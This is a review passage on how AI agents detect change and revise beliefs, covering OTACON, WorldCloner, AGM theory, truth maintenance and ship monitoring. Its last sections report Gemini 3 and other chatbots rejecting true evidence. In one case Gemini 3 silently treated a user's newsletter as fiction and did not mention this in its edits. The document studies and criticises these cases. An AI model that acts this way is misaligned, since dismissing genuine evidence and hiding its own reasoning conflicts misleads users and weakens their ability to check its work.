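OTACON missed most of the changes in three rows of the table. Holder and colleagues explain that these changes hardly affected the classifier's accuracy, so there was little reason to detect them. This is reasonable if the only aim is to recognise activities, but a carer would want to know that every sensor in a bedroom had gone silent. A system with a single explicit rule, that somebody moves in the bedroom every night, would have detected the silence on the first night.

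After the changes, the classifier with OTACON was 92% to 118% as accurate as the standard classifier had been before them. Some results exceeded 100% partly because Holder and colleagues had tuned the OTACON classifier more carefully, and partly because some changes produced more readings to learn from. A classifier that retrained every day, without trying to detect changes, usually did about as well or slightly better. But it received correct answers from the start of the trial, while OTACON received them only after raising an alarm, so detection is most valuable when correct answers are scarce.

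### Rules that the agent learns for itself

People wrote the rules for HYDRA and the Polycraft agents. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) presents WorldCloner, which learns its rules while it acts. Each rule consists of a range of situations, an action and an effect. For example, if the agent uses the yellow key in front of a locked door, the door opens.

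WorldCloner compares every result with its rules:

- If a known effect occurs in a situation just outside a rule's range, the agent widens the range.
- If the situation is within the range but the effect is different, it splits the rule and adds a new one for the exception.
- If no rule applies, it creates one.

The knowledge base grows with use, and one observation is enough to change it. WorldCloner treats a broken rule as a sign that the world has changed. It then uses the corrected rules to simulate the new world and practises in that simulation, so it needs fewer real attempts.

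However, an unexpected effect early in training usually shows that a rule was too broad, while later it may show that the world has changed. A broken rule is good evidence of change only once the agent has learned the old world well, whereas a human author can supply a reliable rule from the start. An agent that learns from one observation, rather than waiting for several failures, could also add a false rule because of a single sensor error.

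Balloch compared WorldCloner with PPO, a common method that learns behaviour without a model of the world, and with DreamerV2, which learns such a model as a neural network. The comparison took place in a small grid world, and the results are averages of three runs.

| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A different key opens the door | DreamerV2 adapted first, then WorldCloner, then PPO |
| Deadly lava becomes safe and offers a shortcut | WorldCloner adapted faster than PPO, and DreamerV2 never found the shortcut |
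| Safe lava becomes harmful | WorldCloner and DreamerV2 adapted equally fast, and PPO never fully recovered |

The neural model was faster than the symbolic rules when the key changed. WorldCloner's clearest advantage over the neural model was with the shortcut across the lava, but even a perfect detector of broken rules could miss that change if the agent never stepped on the lava again.

### How far the results can be compared

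It is tempting to line up the detection rates and conclude that explicit models do better.

| Agent | What it observes | What its designers supplied | Correct detections | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muhammad and colleagues' agent | Correct names of objects | Facts and rules for the whole task | 84.5% | None |
| Goel and colleagues' basic agent | Correct names of objects | Facts and rules that predict the result of every interaction | 83.3% | 3.2% |
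| OTACON, from Holder and colleagues | Sensor readings from homes | Training data and a choice of features | 59% | 3% |

The rates do not support that conclusion, because the Polycraft agents started with an almost complete description of an orderly world, while OTACON had to learn the habits of real people from simple sensors. The changes also differed. A new object with an unfamiliar name is easy to detect, whereas three of the changes that Holder and colleagues tested barely affected accuracy. Without those three, OTACON's average would have been 84%.

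Even the false-alarm rates differ more than they appear to, because Goel and colleagues' agent had to avoid false alarms for about 12 episodes on average before the change, and OTACON for about 40. Per episode, OTACON raised roughly a third as many false alarms, although a day in a home and a game of Polycraft are hardly comparable episodes. Still, OTACON's results show that an agent can keep false alarms rare in noisy data without hand-written rules.

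Comparisons within a single study are more trustworthy than comparisons across studies, because the world and the changes stay the same. Goel and colleagues' tests suggest that an agent notices changes in a subject better when it has expectations about that subject. Adding the behaviour model raised the detection of new goals by 26 percentage points. The model's expectations were statistical and learned from data, so what an agent has expectations about seems to matter more for detection than whether those expectations are rules or probabilities. Muhammad and colleagues' results also support this, since their agent had explicit rules and still overlooked the walls.

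The case for explicit models is stronger for adapting to a change than for noticing it. HYDRA could identify the cart's mass as the problem and correct only that part of its model, while OTACON had to retrain its classifier. But HYDRA can repair only the quantities its designers listed. In Science Birds, these were gravity, the birds' speed and the pigs' resilience, so HYDRA could have detected a storm but could not have added wind to its model.

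A direct test would give a rule-based detector and a probabilistic one the same descriptions of the same Polycraft games, with the same hidden changes introduced after the same delay. It would also vary how much of the rule base the designers supplied, since none of these studies measured how quickly detection gets worse as more rules are missing.

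## Deciding whether the observation or the belief is wrong

A contradiction shows only that something is false, so the designers of HYDRA and of Pasini and Baralis's system decided in advance which side to treat as wrong. HYDRA changes its model of the world when a prediction fails, while Pasini and Baralis's system treats a label as possibly wrong when an image breaks a rule. For the Rotterdam–Singapore pair, Reiter's method left four possible sources of error: each of the two reports, the unique identifier and the speed limit.

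Few people would suspect the speed limit, because although the true maximum may be 70 knots instead of 60, no believable limit would make the voyage possible. Choosing among the other three possibilities takes knowledge about receivers, crews and identifiers that the contradiction does not supply. If the Singapore report is false, somebody should check a receiver, but if two ships share an identifier, somebody should look for the second ship.

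### The AGM theory of belief revision

Belief revision means changing a set of beliefs to take in new information while keeping the set consistent. The standard theory, AGM, takes its name from the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of statements, K, that contains all its own logical consequences. The theory describes three operations:

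- **Expansion** adds a statement, along with everything that then follows, and removes nothing. It suits information that is consistent with K.
- **Contraction** gives up a statement without adopting its opposite. The agent also has to give up enough other beliefs that the statement no longer follows from the rest.
- **Revision** adds a statement that may contradict K and removes whatever is necessary to keep the result consistent.

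An agent can revise its set of beliefs K by a statement φ in two steps. It first contracts K by "not φ", so that what remains no longer rules out φ, and then expands the result by φ.

Delgrande and Levesque, in *Belief Revision with Sensing and Fallible Actions*, list the eight postulates that AGM sets for revision. Four of them carry most of the meaning:

- The revised beliefs include φ. This is the *success* postulate.
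- If φ is consistent with K, the agent adds φ and gives up nothing.
- The revised beliefs are consistent, unless φ contradicts itself.
- Logically equivalent statements lead to the same revised beliefs, however somebody words them.

Language models violate the last of these, since Du and colleagues found that wording affects whether a model accepts a claim.

The postulates are based on *minimal change*, which means keeping as many of the old beliefs as possible. There are often several ways to do this, so the theory also needs a ranking of beliefs by *entrenchment*, or how reluctantly the agent gives them up. When the agent has to give up a belief, it chooses the least entrenched one whose removal restores consistency.

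The ordering can also rank whole situations by plausibility. Hunter's *Belief Modeling for Maritime Surveillance* gives the example of an intelligence agency that believes a person is in Canada, the United States or Mexico, then learns that the person is in none of them. If the agency ranks countries by their distance from North America, it will now believe that the person is in Greenland, Russia or Guatemala. That ranking seems poor for somebody who may have taken a plane, since London would be more plausible than Greenland. Either ranking is compatible with AGM.

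### Three beliefs and one report

Suppose a ship monitor believes three things:

1. The Anna was in Rotterdam at 10:00.
2. No ship can get from Rotterdam to Singapore in an hour.
3. Only the Anna uses the Anna's identifier.

It then learns that a ship using the Anna's identifier was in Singapore at 11:00. This contradicts the three beliefs together, but giving up any one of them removes the contradiction.

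The monitor can choose which by using a method that Delgrande and Levesque adopt from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. The method ranks each possible situation with a whole number, and lower ranks are more plausible. The agent believes whatever is true in every situation of rank 0. Suppose the designer adds 1 to a situation's rank if belief 3 is false in it, 2 if belief 1 is false, and 5 if belief 2 is false.

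| False beliefs | Rank | Compatible with the news from Singapore? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | No |
| 3 only | 1 | Yes |
| 1 only | 2 | Yes |
| 2 only | 5 | Yes |
| Two or more | 3 or higher | Yes |

The news eliminates the situation in which all three beliefs are true. The most plausible remaining situation has rank 1, so the monitor keeps beliefs 1 and 2 and concludes that another ship is using the Anna's identifier. It now believes that belief 3 is false, rather than just dropping it, because beliefs 1 and 2 imply that the ship in Singapore was not the Anna.

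If the designer had trusted the register of identifiers more than the Rotterdam receiver and swapped the 1 and the 2, the monitor would have concluded that the Anna was not in Rotterdam at 10:00. Both results satisfy every AGM postulate, so the revised beliefs are consistent either way, but whether they are true depends on the ranking.

### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

With three beliefs, anyone can see which ones clash. In a knowledge base with thousands of statements, the system first has to find them. A truth maintenance system, the technique behind the General Diagnostic Engine, does this by recording the reasons for every statement it derives. For the two ship reports, the record might look like this:

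| Statement | Reasons | Assumptions it rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. The Rotterdam receiver works | Assumed | A |
| B. The Singapore receiver works | Assumed | B |
| C. One identifier belongs to one ship | Assumed | C |
| D. No ship exceeds 60 knots | Assumed | D |
| E. The Anna was in Rotterdam at 10:00 | First report, A, C | A, C |
| F. The Anna was in Singapore at 11:00 | Second report, B, C | B, C |
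| G. The Anna sailed at over 5,000 knots | E, F, the distance | A, B, C |
| H. The Anna's berth in Rotterdam was occupied at 10:00 | E, the berth plan | A, C |

G contradicts D. The system combines the assumptions behind the two statements and gets the conflict set {A, B, C, D} without searching the rest of the knowledge base. It can store this set and avoid accepting all four assumptions together again.

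The record also shows which other beliefs have to change. If an operator withdraws assumption A, the system withdraws E, G and H, which depended on it, and keeps F. If a harbour camera had also shown a ship in the berth, H would have a second reason and the system would keep it.

An AGM agent keeps no such record, so after giving up E it may still believe H, even though its only reason for believing H is gone. H contradicts nothing, and minimal change favours keeping it. A truth maintenance system's record does not show which of the four assumptions is false, however, so the system still needs an ordering or some other way to choose. It can also use a lot of memory, since a single statement may rest on many alternative sets of assumptions.

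### When the new information is false

The main objection to AGM is that its success postulate makes the agent accept every observation, even though observations can be wrong. If the Singapore receiver had garbled one digit and no ship there was using the Anna's identifier, the monitor in the example would still accept the report and then look for an impostor that does not exist.

The order of arrival would also matter. If the news from Singapore had come first, it would have been an old belief, and the Rotterdam position would have been beyond doubt. AGM therefore has the opposite bias to a system that merges each report into its beliefs on arrival. Delgrande and Levesque call the assumption that the newest information deserves the most trust *recency*. They adopt it because it is simple but note that it is disputed.

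One remedy, as in Reiter's method, is to keep the success postulate but have the monitor learn only that the Singapore receiver made the report, not that the report is true. The monitor then has a fourth belief, that the receiver works. If the designer ranks this belief as the easiest to give up, the monitor keeps the other three and concludes that the receiver made a mistake. However, the designer has to represent every source this way and decide how far to trust each one.

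Another remedy is to screen new information before revising any beliefs. The system keeps a core of beliefs fixed and rejects any report that contradicts them. If the speed limit is in the core, the system rejects a message giving a tanker's speed as 5,000 knots. But the report from Singapore passes the screen, because it breaks the speed limit only in combination with the report from Rotterdam. A larger core would catch more false reports, but no observation could correct a mistake in the core.

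A system can also weigh the old belief against the new report. Delgrande and Levesque suggest extending their method so that an agent who believes a light is off, and hears from an unreliable source that it is on, still believes it is off but with less confidence. Ranks make this easy to calculate. Suppose the monitor believes the Anna is in Rotterdam, the most plausible situation in which she is elsewhere has rank 3, and each contrary report counts for 2. One report lowers that rank to 1, so the monitor still believes the Anna is in Rotterdam, but less firmly. A second report leads it to believe she is elsewhere.

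| Contrary reports | Rank of "in Rotterdam" | Rank of "elsewhere" | What the monitor believes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | The Anna is in Rotterdam |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | The Anna is in Rotterdam |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | The Anna is elsewhere |

A single false report therefore does little harm, and a true one overrides the belief once something confirms it. This seems the best policy when the designer has some idea of how reliable each source is, and it fits the practice of treating repeated failures as evidence of a lasting change. The reports must be independent, though. If one fake GPS signal produced both contrary reports, the system should give the second no weight.

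### Trusting the background knowledge and correcting the sensors

*Detecting and Repairing Anomalous Evolutions in Noisy Environments* (Angiulli, Greco and Palopoli, 2010) studies agents whose sensors are of unknown reliability. These agents trust their background knowledge completely, so they can detect a faulty sensor only when its readings contradict that knowledge.

Their example is an agent that parks cars in a garage with two buildings, one on either side of an elevator. Three sensors give it information:

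- Sensor s₁ indicates whether a level has a free space in either building.
- Sensor s₂ indicates which building has a free space on the agent's level.
- Sensor s₃ indicates whether there is a free space on the agent's level of the building it is in.

The background knowledge contains the rule that if sensor s₁ signalled a space on this level and sensor s₂ signalled one in this building, there is a space here. The agent is on level 2 of the left building. s₁ has signalled a space on level 2, s₂ has signalled one in the left building, and sensor s₃ signals that there is none.

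Angiulli and colleagues define a *repair* as a version of the agent's history with the sensed values changed to agree with the background knowledge. Here, changing any one of the three readings is enough. If s₃ is wrong, the agent should look around for the space. If s₂ is wrong, it should try the building on the right, and if s₁ is wrong, it should try another level. Some versions of the method prefer repairs that change as little as possible, but that does not help the agent choose between these three, since each changes one reading.

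The method applies Reiter's diagnosis to sensors instead of circuit parts, and like the original, it can find the wrong fault when the background knowledge is wrong. For example, another driver could have taken the last space after the agent read s₁ and s₂. All three sensors would then have been right when read, but the method would still identify a sensor as faulty, even though the mistake is in the rule, which ignores the time between readings.

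Finding the clashes and the repairs can take a lot of computation. Angiulli and colleagues study several kinds of background rules. One kind lacks negation as failure ("not" in the sense of "the system cannot derive it") but can conclude that something is false, so contradictions are possible. A computer can draw all the conclusions of such rules in polynomial time. Even so, the complexity of detection and repair ranges up to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, the same level as the search for outliers in general logic programs. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from the number of possible histories. As with outliers, Angiulli and colleagues translate the search for repairs into disjunctive logic programs, so existing solvers can do it.

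### When the agent's own action is the mistake

An agent that acts also has to consider whether it did what it meant to do. In an example from Delgrande and Levesque, three switches are off, and an agent in bad light reaches for the centre switch but accidentally flips the left one. It now believes that the centre switch is on and the left one is off. If it then finds the left switch on, it should conclude that it flipped the wrong switch.

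The method distinguishes what the agent did from what it believes it did. The designer lists which actions the agent could mistake for one another, such as pushing neighbouring buttons. The list can depend on the circumstances. For example, the agent might confuse buttons only when the light is off. After each action, the agent assumes that it did what it intended, but keeps the alternatives and ranks them as less plausible.

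In another example, an agent tries to paint an object red without knowing its original colour. The object is not red at the start, and the painting fails without the agent noticing. The agent then looks and sees that the object is not red.

| What may have happened | Colour now | Rank before looking | Rank after looking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not red at first, painting worked | Red | 0 | 2 |
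| Red at first, painting worked | Red | 0 | 2 |
| Not red at first, painting failed | Not red | 1 | 0 |
| Red at first, painting failed | Red | 1 | 3 |

Before looking, the agent believes that the object is red, because it is red in both situations of rank 0. Only one situation fits what the agent then sees, and it moves to rank 0. The method raises the ranks of the other three by 2, which makes them less plausible than any situation that agrees with the observation. The agent now believes that the painting failed and that the object was not red to begin with.

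The method makes the other situations less plausible but does not delete them, so the agent can return to them later. Delgrande and Levesque point out that an earlier method deleted every situation that disagreed with what the agent sensed, so two conflicting sensor reports would have left the agent with contradictory beliefs. A Bayesian agent has a similar problem, because it cannot return to a hypothesis once its probability has reached zero.

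In the basic version of the theory, sensing is always correct, and only actions and what others tell the agent can be wrong. Yet if somebody tells the agent that the object is red after it has seen that it is not, the agent believes the false statement because it is more recent. Delgrande and Levesque describe a fix that gives each situation two numbers instead of one. Sensing changes the first number, being told changes the second, and the agent compares the second only when the first is equal, so what it is told never outweighs what it observes. They also say that their framework could represent noisy sensors, and they credit earlier researchers with theories of unreliable observations. As they present it, however, an agent that finds a switch in an unexpected position can doubt that it acted as it intended, but it cannot doubt what it sees.

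### A design for monitoring ships

Hunter (2009) applied AGM to maritime surveillance. Existing rule-based systems mostly contained rules of the form "if this condition holds, report an anomaly". Hunter wanted a system that would also change its beliefs about a ship, and so might recognise a threat before anything happened. The proposed system works as follows:

1. A program that has learned from past voyages predicts each ship's path from its type and its movements so far.
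2. Rules from military experts derive new facts from the incoming reports.
3. If the new facts contradict the predictions, the system revises its beliefs.
4. An operator receives a notification and the revised beliefs.

Conflicts would be common, since a study that Hunter cites estimated that people can predict the behaviour of only about 80% of vessels. Hunter includes expert rules because a program that only learns from data can learn to classify bad behaviour as normal. For example, if every fishing boat from some country fishes illegally on the way home, illegal fishing becomes part of the usual pattern.

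In a simplified version of the design, each ship is a merchant ship, a fishing vessel, a ferry or a terrorist vessel. Fishing vessels and ferries stay in certain zones, and merchant ships follow predictable routes. If a ship recorded as a fishing vessel is reported far outside the fishing zones, either its position or its type must be wrong. Hunter ranks the type as less reliable because a crew can state a false type more easily than it can falsify a position. The system therefore accepts the position and chooses a new type based on how common each kind of ship is in the area.

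Hunter argues that experts can provide such rankings more easily than probabilities. An officer may be able to rank possible explanations by likelihood but cannot reliably assign a number to each. That is plausible for a single ship, but Hunter also says that experts could, with enough time, rank the alternatives to every possible state of the world, which seems far too optimistic. With the thousand ships in the simplified version, there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign the types alone, so a general rule, such as trusting positions over types, is the only practical choice.

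However, the interference zones that Raymaker and colleagues found suggest that a general rule can become outdated. If a counterfeit GPS signal moved a fishing boat's reported position out of its zone, Hunter's system would accept the false position and change the boat's correct type, perhaps to "terrorist". To avoid this error, the system would need to treat the reliability of reported positions as a belief that it can also revise. It would also conclude that the ferry at Dunkirk is not a ferry, because its rule that ferries stay in their zones has no exceptions.

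Hunter had not built the system, so no test shows how often it would blame the wrong side.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, Google's language model Gemini 3 wrongly doubted the evidence instead of its own belief when it struggled to accept that the year was 2025. Its training data ended in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model a day before its release on November 18, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). Karpathy's own account appears in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

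Karpathy told the model it was 2025, and the model replied that he must be trying to trick it. When he showed it articles and images from that year, it called them fakes, argued that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated, and cited small details in image-search thumbnails as proof. Karpathy then realised that he had not switched on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the date itself and accepted it. He also suspected that he had an early version with outdated built-in instructions.

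Gemini 3 correctly detected that the date in Karpathy's documents conflicted with what it had learned in training, but it kept its belief about the year and gave up the belief that the documents were genuine. Some suspicion was reasonable, since people try to trick language models with fabricated documents. All the evidence also came through one person, so if he was lying, ten articles proved little more than one. But Gemini 3 should have trusted its belief about the date much less than it did. People use language models for months or years after training ends, so the latest date in a model's training data is a poor guide to today's date.

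The search tool did not always solve the problem. Mowshowitz quotes another user saying that Gemini often doubted the date during programming work and sometimes doubted its search results. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a February 2026 blog post, Jeff Kaufman describes asking Gemini 3 who led the US Department of War. It answered correctly, but in its reasoning it had described the news reports it found as satire or an alternate reality. Kaufman writes that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer after wasting effort on such theories.

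Alice Blair, a writer also quoted by Mowshowitz, asked Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent AI news. The model's instructions gave the correct date, but in its reasoning it treated that as a future date and the newsletter as fiction. It returned the edits without mentioning this. If a model treats true reports as fiction, it has no reason to check them for factual errors. As in Luo and colleagues' experiments, the user would have learned of the conflict only by reading the model's reasoning.

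Similar complaints appear on Google's developer forum. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reports that Gemini 2.5 called the date on a security-camera picture incorrect. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)*, a model treated a 2026 date in a user's log as a software bug. Such a mistake could lead a programmer to look for a bug that does not exist. The reports that specify a version concern Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, so they don't show whether the newer Gemini 4 behaves this way.

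Nobody outside Google knows the cause. Blair suspects that extensive training on tests made Gemini 3 too ready to treat any situation as a test. A reader commenting on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wonders whether the behaviour is a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in its input. If so, Google faced the same trade-off as a designer who screens observations, because a stricter screen rejects more true claims along with more false ones.

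Other companies' products have also rejected true reports. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes how the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, within hours of the event in January 2026. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. When researchers at Columbia University put the same question to ChatGPT two days after the attack, it searched the web and answered correctly. The researchers concluded that the main fault lay in how the product decides when to search. A chatbot that assumes an event did not happen because it has no record of it is making a closed-world assumption, even though the world has changed since its training.

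### Telling a model what to believe

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to accept its input. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, and recommends telling it to treat the supplied text as the only source of truth. This amounts to imposing the success postulate and has the same drawback. Lai and Huang found that models adopted more false answers when the prompt gave a passage priority over their own knowledge.

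An instruction may also change only part of what a model has learned. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured a model's current year by asking it directly and by having it continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". Continuing with "was" treats the year as past, while "is" or "will" treats it as present or future, so the year at which the model's preference switches is the current year implied by its grammar. In 13 models not yet trained to follow instructions, this year was on average within about 10 months of the end of the training data.

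The researchers then told instruction-trained models that it was some other year, trying 351 different years. The models stated the new year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by their verb tenses matched it only 1.7% of the time. Further training on text with altered dates moved the implied year to the target in only one of eight models. Directly editing a model's weights could change either the stated or the implied year, but changing one did not change the other.

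An AGM agent that accepts a new date also accepts everything that follows from it, but these models could give a new date while other behaviour still reflected the old one. Similarly, Gemini 3 gave current answers while its reasoning described the present as hypothetical, and van Adrichem and colleagues cite Karpathy's experience as one reason for their study. But they tested openly available models, not Gemini, and choosing a verb tense is much simpler than judging whether a news report is genuine.
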